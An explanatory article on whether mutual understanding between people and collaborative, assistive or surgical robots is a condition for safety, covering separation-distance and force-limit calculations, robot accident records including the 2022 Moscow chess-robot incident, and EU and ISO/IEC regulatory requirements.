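# Mutual understanding between people and collaborative or assistive medical robots as a condition for safety

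## The machines, and what mutual understanding means

Collaborative robots move while sharing a workspace with people. Assistive medical machines physically help a patient or clinician with feeding, steering, support, exercise or surgery. Both bring powered machinery within reach of a human body, which factories long avoided by caging robots. Without the cage, safety depends on limits engineers build into the machine, such as low force and automatic stops, and perhaps also on whether the person and the machine can anticipate each other. Researchers disagree about how much that anticipation matters, and its importance may well differ between a robot arm in a car plant and one that brings a fork to someone's mouth.

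### The machines

An industrial arm is a chain of powered joints with a tool at the end. The International Organization for Standardization's standard for such robots, *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* (2025), covers automatically controlled manipulators that users can reprogram for different jobs and that have at least three programmable axes (powered joints). At a shared bench, the arm might fetch parts, hold a workpiece still or drive screws while a worker does the more delicate tasks. The International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body, distinguishes four levels of collaboration: working alongside each other without a fence, taking turns on the same part, working on the part at the same time, and having the robot respond to the worker's movements as they happen. The last two are still uncommon.

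With most surgical robots, the surgeon sits at a console and moves two hand controls, and the robot reproduces those movements on a smaller scale with instruments inside the patient. Other surgical robots hold a saw or drill that the surgeon guides by hand, and resist when the tool strays from the planned cut. The patient is usually asleep, so the people who need to understand the robot are the surgeon and the staff around the table.

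Rehabilitation robots exercise a patient's arm or leg after a stroke or an injury, either by moving the limb or by resisting the patient's own effort. An exoskeleton is a wearable frame with motors at joints such as the hip and knee. Assistive arms are mounted on a wheelchair or a table and reach for things when their user cannot. An ordinary powered wheelchair follows a joystick, while "smart" versions add sensors and do part of the steering.

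*Helping People Through Space and Time* (Newman, Aronson and colleagues, 2022) reviews more than 200 papers on assistive robots and proposes viewing these robots as autonomous in their actions but subordinate in their goals. An assistive robot chooses how to move, and the user decides what the movement is for. A conventional robot controls both its actions and its goal, while a white cane controls neither. The paper offers this as a perspective on any robot and includes coaching robots, which give no physical help and so are not assistive medical machines in the sense above. An assistive robot cannot serve a goal that its software has failed to identify, and many users have trouble communicating their goals by pointing, pressing buttons or speaking.

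### From "cobot" to "collaborative application"

General Motors started a project in 1994 to make robot-like equipment safe enough to team with people, and its foundation paid for research the next year. J. Edward Colgate and Michael Peshkin invented the device in 1996, and Brent Gillespie, a postdoctoral researcher who worked with them at Northwestern University, coined the name "cobot". The first cobots could not move a load by themselves. The worker pushed a heavy part while the computer steered it along the right path into place. Van der Hoeven (2025) recounts in *ANSI and A3 Publish Revised R15.06 Industrial Robot Safety Standard* that this was meant to reduce injuries by making the human coworker the source of power.

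Later cobots had motors, and manufacturers came to use the word for light arms that work without a fence. The term "co-robot" came into use separately, with the National Robotics Initiative, which the US National Science Foundation and other federal agencies launched in 2011 to fund research on robots that work beside or directly with people. Liu and Tomizuka (2018), in *Robot Safe Interaction System for Intelligent Industrial Co-Robots*, report that Volkswagen and BMW brought human-robot cooperation to final assembly lines in 2013, and describe co-robots as independent entities that make their own decisions. A co-robot in this sense leaves its user much more to predict than the original cobot, which did not move until somebody pushed it.

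The committee that revised the industrial standards in 2025 dropped the term "collaborative robot". ISO's reasoning is that collaboration is a feature of the application and not of the robot alone, so only an application can be developed and tested as collaborative. IEEE's reference page *Collaborative robots* gives the example of an arm that may need fencing when it has a sharp tool but may need none when it does light assembly at reduced speed. Rosanne Jessop, who runs the Australian and New Zealand branch of the safety-equipment firm Pilz, says in Packaging News' *What's in a name*, "A collaborative robot does not exist." The American standard R15.06-2025, which van der Hoeven describes as an adaptation of the ISO texts, discourages the term "cobot" for the same reason.

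Its replacement is "collaborative application", meaning one that contains at least one collaborative task. A collaborative task is any part of the robot's sequence during which the robot application and an operator are inside the same safeguarded space. This definition concerns location and does not require a shared goal or that either party can anticipate the other. It also applies only in industry, and other rules govern the medical and assistive machines that the ISO standard excludes. Part 1 excludes medical and healthcare robots, prosthetics and any machine that lifts or transports people. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025), which covers applications and robot cells, excludes medical uses, the healthcare of a person and prosthetics.

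### What it means to understand a partner

Several older ideas feed into the notion of mutual understanding, and each covers something that the others miss.

The concept of situation awareness comes from aviation research. Mica Endsley, the American engineer who gave it its standard form, divides it into three levels, which are perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means, and predicting what comes next. For example, someone driving a smart wheelchair through a doorway sees the door frame close to the right wheel, understands that the chair has slowed because its sensors have detected the frame, and expects the chair to swing left. A driver who reaches only the first level sees the frame and feels the chair slow, but concludes that the joystick has failed and pushes harder. Cañas (2022), in *AI and Ethics When Human Beings Collaborate With AI Agents*, argues that understanding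 a partner requires both paying attention to what the partner is doing and interpreting it correctly, and that people are poor at the first. He cites interviews in which 12 specialists in ergonomics and human factors almost unanimously named weak monitoring as the main obstacle to automation. This is expert opinion rather than measurement, but it is a reason to worry about any safety plan that relies on the user to keep watching.

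Situation awareness describes one person's knowledge. Two partners also need to know what the other knows, which the psychologist Herbert Clark calls common ground. In *Common Ground*, Clark (2025) includes whatever the members of a group know, believe, perceive or assume and also take themselves to have in common. If two friends are to meet at a museum at noon, each must expect to be there, take it that they both expect this, and take it that they both take it so. Spelling out these layers (I know, you know that I know, and so on) to four levels produces 30 separate propositions for two people and 120 for three, so nobody can be checking them one at a time. A more plausible account, which Clark takes from the philosopher David Lewis, relies on a shared basis, which is an event that indicates the fact to each person and also indicates that the other has witnessed the event.

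A rehabilitation robot that counts down aloud before it bends a patient's knee provides such a basis for the patient and the therapist, because both hear the count and each can see the other hearing it. The robot's software, however, has no grounds for treating the warning as received unless its sensors register some sign that the patient heard, such as a nod or a spoken "yes". People check for such signs all the time in conversation. Clark calls this grounding, and it aims only to establish a thing "well enough for current purposes". Grounding has to cover timing as well as subject matter. *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) gives the example of two pianists, who must play the same duet and also match each other's entrances, loudness and tempo.

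Around 1990, the AI researchers Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque developed a theory of joint intention to explain what separates a team from people who merely want the same thing. In their theory, each member commits to working towards the shared goal, and a member who privately concludes that the goal is achieved, impossible or no longer relevant must tell the others. For example, an exoskeleton's controller might detect that a knee motor is overheating when its wearer is halfway out of a chair. Cutting the power at once would end the joint action without notice. Under Cohen and Levesque's rule, the controller would warn the wearer while the motor could still lower them back into the seat.

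Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004), in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, turned such ideas into requirements for engineers. Partners in a joint activity need a usually tacit agreement to work together, which the paper calls a Basic Compact. They must also be able to predict and redirect each other, and maintain common ground. A motorised arm that holds the camera during keyhole surgery illustrates these requirements. The surgeon can predict the camera's movement if it follows the instrument tip in the same way every time, and can redirect it if a spoken command or a pedal changes the view. Common ground has broken down if the surgeon says "left" to mean the patient's left but the software interprets the command as the left of the screen.

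Two of these requirements conflict, because a machine that adapts to its operator becomes harder to predict. Klein, Woods and colleagues warned in 2004 that operators may then become reluctant to adapt in return. They also doubted that any automation "today or on the horizon" could enter fully into the compacts people make with each other; at best it might one day be a teammate in the way a young child or a novice is. Their forecast deserves little weight now, but Clark, writing two decades later with chatbots in mind, still describes artificial agents as nonstandard partners. They lack a biography, which limits the common ground they can build with a particular person, and people deal with them through a kind of pretence, treating them as real agents of an odd type.

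The mutual understanding needed for safety is narrower than full teamwork. It exists when the person and the machine can each predict the other well enough to act safely, and each can find out when the other is wrong. The machine's prediction is a forecast computed by its software, which can be good or bad and implies no inner life. Each needs a way to detect the other's mistakes because both will sometimes be wrong, and an unnoticed mistake continues until something stops it. Being able to predict a machine is different from being able to control it. An exoskeleton's wearer might foresee the next step perfectly and still be unable to prevent it. In *How to make automated systems team players*, Christoffersen and Woods (2002) ask that users be able to see what a machine is doing and will do next, and also be able to redirect it.

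### A strong claim and a weak one

People who say that understanding is a condition for safety may be making the strong claim that no machine of this kind is safe unless the person and the machine understand each other. Or they may be making the weak claim that understanding removes some of the risks that physical safeguards leave.

Eder, Harper and Leonards (2014), in *Towards the Safety of Human-in-the-Loop Robotics*, come close to the strong claim that mutual understanding is a condition for safety. They argue that a robotic co-worker must meet the innate expectations of the people around it to reach high levels of safety, because people read purpose into any movement by another agent. A person might take a slow handover of soup as a warning that it is hot or as reluctance to let go. To meet these expectations, the robot needs a model of human action and must communicate its intentions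 clearly and in good time. They think this matters more as the robot's behaviour becomes more varied, because a worker can no longer rely on habit when the robot selects among several tasks. However, this is a position paper, and they say it raises more questions than it answers. It reports no trial showing that robots that meet people's expectations cause fewer injuries.

Liu and Tomizuka's software fits the weak claim. It predicts where a person will move and plans the robot's path around that prediction. They recommend adding it on top of other safety mechanisms, in the mechanics, the motors and the low-level control, to handle the collisions that happen anyway. This is because the software's guarantee holds only under assumptions about human behaviour, and a person can always find a way to collide with an arm on a fixed base, especially on purpose.

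The two claims need different evidence. Eder and colleagues explain that a certificate of safety gives assurance that a system poses no unacceptable risk, so a system can be "safe" even if harm remains possible. One machine that is acceptably safe around people who misread it would therefore refute the strong claim. The first cobots seem to qualify, since they could not drive themselves into anyone. A defender of the claim could reply that the worker supplied every push and always knew when the cobot would move, so the design itself provided the understanding. The weak claim needs only one kind of accident that safeguards fail to stop and better prediction prevents. It would fail if safeguards left nothing to prevent, or if signals made people careless enough to cancel the benefit. The difference between the claims can affect an assessor's decision about an arm too feeble to injure anyone.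 An assessor who accepts the weak claim could approve the arm and treat a signal light as an extra, while one who accepts the strong claim would first want proof that people can tell what the arm is about to do.

### The bench and the table

Two imagined machines make the question easier to follow. One is an arm at an assembly bench that picks parts from a conveyor belt and passes them to a worker, much as in an example that Eder and colleagues give. The arm must come within the worker's reach to be of any use. The worker needs to know which part is coming, where it will stop and when the gripper will let go. The machine needs to forecast the worker's hands, and Liu and Tomizuka show what that can amount to in practice. In their example a person accepts a workpiece with the left hand, and the planner looks for the movement that minimises

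$$J_R=\int_0^T \left( \lVert \theta(t)-\mathcal{D}(p_l(t)) \rVert^2 + \lVert u_R(t) \rVert^2 \right) dt$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the angles of the arm's joints, $p_l$ for the position of the left hand, $\mathcal{D}(p_l)$ for the joint angles that would bring the end of the arm to that hand, and $u_R$ for the accelerations of the joints. The formula penalises distance from the left hand and large accelerations, added up over a look-ahead time $T$. A separate constraint keeps every point of the arm at least a distance $d_{min}$ from the right hand. The planner treats the left hand as a destination and the right hand as an obstacle. If a worker reached for the part with the right hand instead, the arm would keep its distance from that hand, and the formula gives the robot no way to tell the worker why.

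The other machine feeds a person who cannot use their hands. Newman and colleagues describe someone with a spinal cord injury eating with friends at a restaurant while a robotic arm carries the food from plate to mouth. Suppose the arm holds a fork and watches the plate and the diner's face through cameras. For each bite it must select a piece of food, pick it up, carry it to the mouth, wait until the diner is ready, and withdraw. Its intent at any moment is the action it has selected together with the goal that action serves, for instance moving the fork forward to deliver a piece of potato. Its belief is the set of probabilities it assigns to what the diner might want, say 0.6 for potato, 0.3 for carrot and 0.1 for a pause. An open mouth could mean that the diner is ready for the fork or about to answer a friend. The arm must also avoid hitting the friends, although it does not serve their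 goals.

The bench arm can do its job without touching anyone, whereas the feeding arm has to bring a utensil to the diner's face. The worker can step back, push the arm aside or reach for a stop button. The diner can turn away or call out, but neither is easy with a fork in the mouth.

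## Where misunderstanding can injure someone

A wrong expectation can injure someone only if a person or a machine acts on it, the resulting movement has enough force or sharpness to cause harm, and nothing interrupts it. To find out whether misunderstanding matters for a particular machine, an assessor has to list the possible mistakes and work out what would happen in the second or two after each one.

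### Going through a task

The assessor first divides the task at every point where the arm starts or stops, the tool touches something or lets go, or control passes from the person to the machine. At each point they write down what the person probably expects next and what the software predicts about the person. They then suppose each expectation is wrong and trace the movement until it reaches a body. The point needs no more work if some physical measure would stop the movement or make it harmless even if nobody noticed the mistake. Otherwise, the assessor marks it.

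Applied to the bench arm and the feeding arm, the method gives a list like this one.

| Moment | The person's possible mistake | The software's possible mistake | Possible injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bench arm brings a part | Expects the arm to stop short, and leans in | Forecasts that the worker will stay back | The part hits the worker's head |
| Gripper opens | Thinks the gripper is still holding the part | Registers a touch as a firm grasp | The part falls on a foot |
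| Bench arm stands still | Thinks the job is over, and reaches in | Treats the space as empty because no sensor covers the hand | The arm restarts and crushes the hand |
| Fork nears the mouth | Thinks the arm is waiting, and turns to a friend | Takes a mouth open for speech as readiness to eat | The fork hits the lip, the teeth or an eye |
| Fork is in the mouth | Expects the fork to stay until the lips close | Takes the bite as finished | The tines scrape the gum |
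| Diner coughs | Expects the arm to back away | Follows the moving mouth | The fork goes in too far |

Two mistakes that are harmless on their own can also combine to injure someone. Suppose the fork stops short because the camera has lost the diner's face. The diner thinks the arm can come no closer and leans forward. This brings the face back into view, and the arm resumes its approach. The assessor should therefore test the mistakes in pairs.

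*Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková et al., 2026) compares the 2011 and 2025 editions of the industrial standards and reports that Part 1 now includes reasonably foreseeable misuse in the risk assessment. A worker who reaches under a robot arm because it looks finished is misusing it in a way a designer could foresee.

The software's mistakes can be as serious as the person's. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a driverless taxi that dragged a pedestrian across a San Francisco street. Its perception software misclassified the situation, and the planner then started to pull the car over when it should have stayed still.

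### The three safeguards

The 2011 edition of the standard for robot applications named four methods of collaboration but gave no details for carrying them out. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, the 2025 edition has three: hand-guided control, speed and separation monitoring, and power and force limiting. The fourth, a monitored stop, is now a safety function called monitored standstill, in which the arm stays powered while the controller checks that it does not move. On 7 September 2026 the European Union listed the new editions as harmonised standards, so a machine built to them is presumed to meet the legal requirements they cover.

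Under hand-guided control, the worker moves the arm, usually by a handle near the tool with a switch that they must keep pressed. The arm follows the worker's push, so the worker has little to predict. Mistakes are more likely at the start and end of guiding. For instance, if the controller is set to the wrong load weight, the arm can sink when the worker lets go.

Speed and separation monitoring prevents contact by slowing or stopping the arm as a person approaches. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes cells in which a laser scanner monitors an inner protective field and an outer warning field. The arm runs at full speed while both are empty, slows in proportion to how far a person has moved into the warning field, and stops when the person enters the protective field. If the two fields ended 1.2 m and 2.2 m from it, the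 arm would run at half speed when a person was 1.7 m away.

Power and force limiting allows contact but keeps it below set limits. Hartmann and colleagues explain that the limits come from pain thresholds for 29 regions of the body and that the standard separates two kinds of contact. In quasi-static contact the machine clamps a body part that cannot get away, and in transient contact it knocks a body part that can recoil. For a knock, as *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) sets out, engineers convert the permitted energy into a speed limit. The usual form is

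$$v_{max}=\frac{F_{max}}{\sqrt{k\mu}}, \qquad \mu=\left(\frac{1}{m_r}+\frac{1}{m_h}\right)^{-1}$$

where $F_{max}$ is the largest permitted force on that part of the body, $k$ its stiffness, and $m_r$ and $m_h$ the effective masses of the robot and the body part. Take, purely as an illustration, a limit of 140 N, a stiffness of 75,000 N/m, a hand of 0.6 kg and an arm of 5 kg. The arm may then move at about 0.7 m/s. The formula does not settle the case of a clamped hand, where the injury depends on how hard the motors go on pushing.

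### One separation distance, worked out

Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, give the formula for the protective separation distance from ISO/TS 15066, the 2016 specification on collaborative robots:

$$S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r$$

$S_h$ is how far the person moves before the arm stops, $S_r$ is how far the arm moves before it starts to brake, and $S_s$ is how far it moves while braking. $C$ allows for how far a hand or foot can get into the sensor's field before detection, and $Z_d$ and $Z_r$ allow for errors in locating the person and the robot. Every value in the following example is an assumption.

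| Part of the distance | Assumed values | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Person's approach, $S_h$ | 1.6 m/s for 0.1 s of reaction and 0.3 s of stopping | 0.64 m |
| Arm before braking, $S_r$ | 1.0 m/s for 0.1 s | 0.10 m |
| Arm while braking, $S_s$ | Stopping travel | 0.15 m |
| Allowances, $C + Z_d + Z_r$ | Taken together | 0.30 m |
| Total, $S_p$ | | 1.19 m |

Hartmann and colleagues report that the 2025 standard moved the formulas from the specification into a new Annex L. ISO lists the annex as normative in the table of contents, which makes the calculation a binding part of the standard. They do not reprint the equations, so anyone certifying a cell should take the terms from the annex itself.

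ISO 13855, the related standard on safety distances, has also changed. Motion and Mechatronics gives the 2024 formula as $S = (K \times T) + D_{DS} + Z$, with a minimum of 100 mm, where $K$ is the approach speed and $T$ the time to stop. The older version, which *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) still uses, had a single allowance $C$ in place of the last two terms. The 2016 specification took its $C$ from ISO 13855, so an assessor with an old copy may use an outdated figure.

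The required distance depends heavily on the assumed approach speed. The example uses 1.6 m/s, which ISO 13855 sets for a walking person. The standard's figure for a reaching hand, 2.0 m/s, would raise the distance to 1.35 m. Someone running at 2.5 m/s would cover a metre in the 0.4 s the arm needs, and would meet it just before it stopped. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) uses the same formula but assumes a top speed of 0.8 m/s for the person because the workspace is small, and its values give about 0.35 m. Someone approaching at 1.6 m/s would cover 0.37 m in that robot's 0.23 s of reaction and stopping time, and would reach it before it stopped.

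So the safeguard already contains a prediction about people, which the engineer fixed in advance as a single number. The prediction is crude but usually cautious, and it does not depend on what the person believes about the robot.

The formula also gives a distance within which the arm may not move at any speed. If the arm brakes at a constant rate, halving its speed to 0.5 m/s shortens the required distance to 0.79 m. At a crawl the distance is still 0.46 m, because the person can walk 0.16 m before the arm reacts and the allowances add 0.30 m. An arm that must hand over a part therefore has to stop and let the worker come to it, or rely on force limits for the last half metre. Himmelsbach and colleagues describe a proposal to combine the two methods, in which the arm keeps moving near the operator and stops completely only on contact.

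### The case for safeguards first

ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025*, a summary of Part 1, lists three kinds of measure: inherently safe design, protective measures and information for use. ISO 12100, the general standard on machinery risk, ranks them in that order. A designer should first remove or weaken the hazard, then guard against what remains, and only then warn the user about the rest. The standard uses this order because built-in properties tend to keep working, whereas guards can fail or be defeated and users may not follow the information they are given.

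This is a strong argument, especially for machines whose behaviour varies. A motor too weak to break a finger protects against every misunderstanding, while a signal can correct only those its designer anticipated. The weak motor also protects visitors who have never seen the robot before. It works without people's attention, which matters if Cañas's specialists are right that people monitor automation badly.

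Engineers can also quantify a safeguard. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* explains that the separation distance must be based on worst-case processing times and allow for hardware faults. Nobody can state a comparable worst case for the time a tired worker needs to understand a signal such as a blue light.

The 2025 standard favors this approach. According to IBF Solutions, it creates a class of very weak robots that pose no significant hazard on a reasonable assessment, and it relaxes the requirements for their control systems. This is hard to reconcile with the strong claim.

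A safeguard can be so cautious that it makes the robot useless. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, ran 15,000-second simulations of an arm repeating a pick-and-place task near a moving person. Under a standard separation monitor, the arm completed 41 laps, or one every six minutes. With a controller that let it swerve around the person, it completed 994, or one every 15 seconds. Staff who have to meet a production target under the standard monitor have an obvious motive to defeat the sensor. The 2025 standard includes guidance on preventing this at manual loading stations.

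Parma and colleagues warn that unrestricted swerving might confuse the operator, so their second controller keeps the arm near its planned path. The worry is plausible, but the simulations could not test it because they used recordings of human movement, which do not change in response to the arm.

Another way to recover lost speed makes safety depend on the robot correctly distinguishing people from objects. Himmelsbach and colleagues note that ordinary sensors treat a passing robot trolley as a person. They propose shorter safety distances for trolleys, with thermal cameras to tell the two apart. But clothing and helmets weaken the heat signal. If the software misclassified a heavily clothed worker as a trolley, it would let the arm come too close, and the worker would have no way of knowing about the error.

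### Where the safeguards run out

Safeguards are weakest when the machine is meant to touch someone. Separation monitoring cannot protect someone using a feeding arm, because the fork has to enter their mouth. Force limits help more, but a gentle push at the wrong moment can still make the person choke. Hartmann and colleagues report that the industrial standard now requires a specific risk assessment for contact with the face or head. The designer of a feeding arm can use this method but cannot claim conformity with the standard, because of ISO's exclusions.

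An exoskeleton is in constant contact with its wearer. Its motors must be strong enough to help lift a body, so engineers cannot make them too weak to cause injury. Mechanical stops can keep the knee from bending too far, but the wearer can still fall if they lean left while the controller is preparing a step with the left leg.

A surgical tool is meant to cut, and a force that treats the patient in one place can injure them a few millimetres away. A robot that resists when the saw leaves the planned cut is a physical safeguard, but only if the plan and the patient's position are right. If the patient's leg has shifted and neither the surgeon nor the software detects it, the robot will hold the saw to the wrong line.

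Force limits alone don't make sharp tools safe, because pressure is force divided by area. A push of 10 N, about the weight of a litre of water, produces 1,000 N/cm² if it passes through points with a total area of one square millimetre. The standard has separate pressure limits, which IBF Solutions describes as particularly important for sharp edges. In a factory, the engineer can often cover the blade or keep people away from it. A diner could use a blunter fork or a spoon, though that may rule out some foods.

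A robot can injure someone by dropping a load even when its arm does nothing dangerous. The load can fall if the gripper opens before the worker has a firm hold, whether the mistake is the worker's or the software's, and neither a separation distance nor a force limit on the arm will prevent this. A stop can also drop the load if the gripper needs power to stay closed. IBF Solutions notes that the new "normal stop" function should halt the machine without unintentionally releasing the load. Lighter parts and grippers that stay closed without power reduce the risk considerably, but a safe release still depends on the worker and the robot each interpreting the other correctly.

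A scanner-controlled arm can restart unexpectedly because it may pick up speed again as soon as the scanner's fields are clear. A worker who steps back to see why the arm has stopped can therefore restart it, perhaps while a colleague is leaning over the bench where the scanner cannot detect them. The 2025 standard addresses this with interlocks that prevent a restart until somebody deliberately resets the system. These work well if the person at the reset button can see everyone inside. The problem is harder during repairs, because a worker who frees a jammed arm may be standing in its path when it completes the movement.

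A misread stop is most dangerous when the person's next movement is itself the hazard. At the bench, someone who wrongly thinks the arm has finished will usually walk into the scanner's field, and the scanner will hold the arm still. Someone wearing an exoskeleton that pauses halfway through a step may take the step as complete, shift their weight onto the raised foot and fall. The machine has stopped exactly as its designers intended, and more braking would not have helped. Accidents of this kind give the weak claim its best support, because only a better prediction by the wearer or the controller would prevent them. (Whether standing still is the right response at all is a separate question about safe states.)

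### Accident records

One would like to know how often such things happen. The available counts are small, and investigators compiled them for other purposes.

*Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) reports 41 deaths involving robots, found by a keyword search of a national census of deaths at work. Stationary robots accounted for 83% of them. In 78%, a robot moving under its own power struck the worker, and many of these workers were doing maintenance. Researchers at the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health had earlier found 61 deaths in the same census for 1992 to 2015. Layne's total is smaller even though it covers a longer period, so the two searches must have differed in what they counted as a robot-related death. Most of these years predate the spread of collaborative applications, so the figures mainly describe conventional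 industrial machinery.

Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024), in *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, studied injuries that workers survived. They found 77 robot-related accidents between 2015 and 2022 in the severe injury reports that US employers must send to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) after an amputation, the loss of an eye or a hospital admission. The 54 accidents involving stationary robots caused 66 injuries, mainly finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. The 23 involving mobile robots caused 27 injuries, mainly to legs and feet. The reports leave out milder injuries and most workplaces in states that run their own safety programmes. Neither study can give a rate per hour of work near a robot, because nobody records those hours.

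*Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues, 2016), the best-known analysis for surgery, examined 10,624 reports made to the US Food and Drug Administration from 2000 to 2013. The reports included 144 deaths, 1,391 patient injuries and 8,061 device malfunctions. About 8.6% described instruments operating in unintended ways. Misunderstandings are most likely to be found in this group, but "unintended" might mean a broken cable, a software fault or a surgeon who expected the instrument to do something else. The data are also now old, the reports vary in quality, and a report of a death does not establish that the robot caused it.

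The headline figures of all three studies sort events by the machine, the injury or the malfunction. None has a category for what the person wrongly expected or the software wrongly predicted, so the totals of 41 deaths, 77 workplace accidents and 10,624 surgical reports cannot show whether misunderstanding is a leading cause of injury or a rare one. Maintenance deaths suggest that some workers did not expect the robot to move, but to confirm this an investigator would have to rule out a technical fault or a colleague who switched it on. That requires the controller's log and, if possible, the injured person's account.

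### The chess robot

In July 2022, a camera recorded a chess-playing robot arm breaking a seven-year-old boy's finger at a tournament in Moscow. The arm was playing several children at once. It had just taken one of the boy's pieces, and he replied before it had completed its move. The gripper closed on his finger and held it against the board for several seconds until four adults pulled him free. *The Guardian*, which reported the accident that month from the video and Russian news outlets, wrote that he was able to continue playing the next day with his hand in a cast.

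The boy apparently thought his turn began once his piece was gone, whereas the robot's operators considered it to begin only after the arm had finished. Sergey Smagin, vice-president of the Russian Chess Federation, said the boy had broken the safety rules by not waiting. The software's role is less certain, because the public account relies on the video and officials' remarks and does not include the controller's log. Either no sensor registered the hand, or the controller did not use the signal to stop the gripper.

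A misunderstanding set off this accident. But a gripper needs only a few newtons to lift a chess piece, far less than it takes to break a child's finger. A weaker gripper, or a light beam across the board that stopped the arm whenever a hand came in, would have protected the boy despite the misunderstanding. Instead, the organisers relied on a seven-year-old to follow a rule about waiting while he was in the middle of a game. Such a rule is information for use, the lowest-ranked kind of protection.

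## Deciding what the machine must tell people

A rule such as "wait until the robot has finished" only protects people who can tell when it has finished. After removing or guarding against as many hazards as possible, a designer still has to decide what people need to know to deal with those that remain. European law and the medical standards set some minimum requirements, but these are too general to determine which messages a particular machine must give. The designer has to work out the list of messages from the hazards.

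### Planned actions under the Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, sets health and safety requirements for machines sold in the EU. It replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive and applies from 20 January 2027, according to the EU workplace safety agency EU-OSHA's summary, *Regulation 2023/1230/EU*. Section 1.1.6 of Annex III, on ergonomics, requires manufacturers to minimise the operator's discomfort, fatigue and stress, taking seven principles into account. The last principle is that a machine should, "where relevant", respond to people appropriately and "communicate its planned actions (such as what it is going to do and why)" in a way operators can understand.

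This clause is the closest the Regulation comes to requiring mutual understanding, but it is narrow. It covers only machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can operate at varying levels of autonomy. It does not cover a bench arm that repeats a fixed program, however confusing its movements are. The Regulation's list of definitions does not include "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the clause covers an arm whose vision software learned from examples before delivery and has not changed since. The words "where relevant" are also open to interpretation, and "what" and "why" are only examples of what a machine might communicate. The clause appears among measures against fatigue and stress, and a manufacturer could probably comply without showing that the machine's messages prevent injuries.

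Other provisions in the same annex apply whether or not the software learns. If one control can trigger several actions, the machine must clearly display which action will follow. Each position of a mode selector must correspond to a single mode. Before starting the machine, the operator must be able to check that nobody is in the danger zone, or the control system must prevent a start while somebody is there. If neither is possible, the machine must give a warning by sound or light, and the people at risk must have time to leave or to prevent the start. This provision is a good model for other messages because it specifies who needs the warning, what they will do with it and how early it must come.

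The annex also requires that information not overload the operator. Designers must avoid monitoring that needs long periods of concentration, which is consistent with what Cañas's specialists said about how badly people monitor automation. A manufacturer therefore cannot satisfy the annex by displaying everything the software computes and expecting a worker to watch it all day.

The consolidated text of 29 May 2026 lists one amendment, from 2024, on goods needed in a crisis. A second amendment followed in July 2026. Neither changes the wording on planned actions, but the second affects what the annex will eventually require of machines that use AI.

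### The AI Act and its new dates

The EU's AI Act of 2024 imposes duties on suppliers of "high-risk" AI systems. AI that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if the law also requires an outside body to assess the product. Article 13 requires the supplier to make such a system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately, and to provide instructions that describe what the system can and cannot do. A deployer is an organisation or professional that uses the system, such as a hospital or care home. Someone who uses a feeding arm privately at home is not a deployer, so Article 13 does not require the supplier to make the arm understandable to the person who most needs to understand it.

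The European Commission's *Article 14* covers human oversight during use. The person in charge must be able to interpret the output correctly, override it, and stop the system in a safe state. According to the text reproduced by the law firm activeMind.legal, they must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a system's output. All of this concerns a person's thinking, and regulators have yet to establish how to check it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that it is still hard to define when an overseer recognises automation bias or understands a system's limits well enough.

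These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them because the technical standards and the national authorities were not ready. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act lists by their use, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

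The July amendment moved machinery to another part of the Act's list of product laws, so Articles 13 and 14 will not apply to it directly. Instead, the European Commission must add requirements that reflect those articles to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an account by a French body that follows occupational risks in Europe, cautions that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes. Medical devices were not moved, so the two articles will apply directly to high-risk ones. The Commission may relax particular duties where medical law already gives equal protection.

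The amendment also narrows what counts as a safety component. A component qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks, or if its failure would endanger people or property. Software that detects a worker so that the bench arm can stop clearly qualifies. Software that forecasts the worker's hand movements to save time might not, because under the European Union's explanatory text, AI meant solely for assistance or efficiency has no safety function. The manufacturer would then have to assess whether a bad forecast could injure someone.

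The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 requires medical devices that are also machinery to meet the machinery requirements wherever those are more specific than the regulation's own. The manufacturer of an exoskeleton that keeps adapting to its wearer's gait should therefore also read the machinery clause on planned actions.

### Situation awareness in the medical standard

ISO 10218-1 excludes medical robots, so designers of rehabilitation robots and medical exoskeletons need another standard. The International Electrotechnical Commission's *Medical electrical equipment* (IEC 80601-2-78, 2019) covers robots that physically interact with patients to treat, assess or compensate for impaired movement. It defines situation awareness as the operator's "perception, comprehension and projection" of the robot's behaviour in its environment, which applies Endsley's three levels to a single machine.

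The standard then covers cases where the risk is acceptable only because an operator supervises the robot or interacts with it. The manufacturer must identify the hazards that could follow if the operator loses situation awareness, and must put the necessary information in the documents supplied with the robot. Unlike the EU's clause on planned actions, this duty starts from the hazard and applies whether or not the software learns. It also fits the weak claim about mutual understanding better than the strong one, because it arises only where the safeguards have left the operator something to do. Its main weakness is that an assessor checks compliance by inspecting the manufacturer's risk management file and, where applicable, those documents, so a robot might have a thorough file and still baffle its operator.

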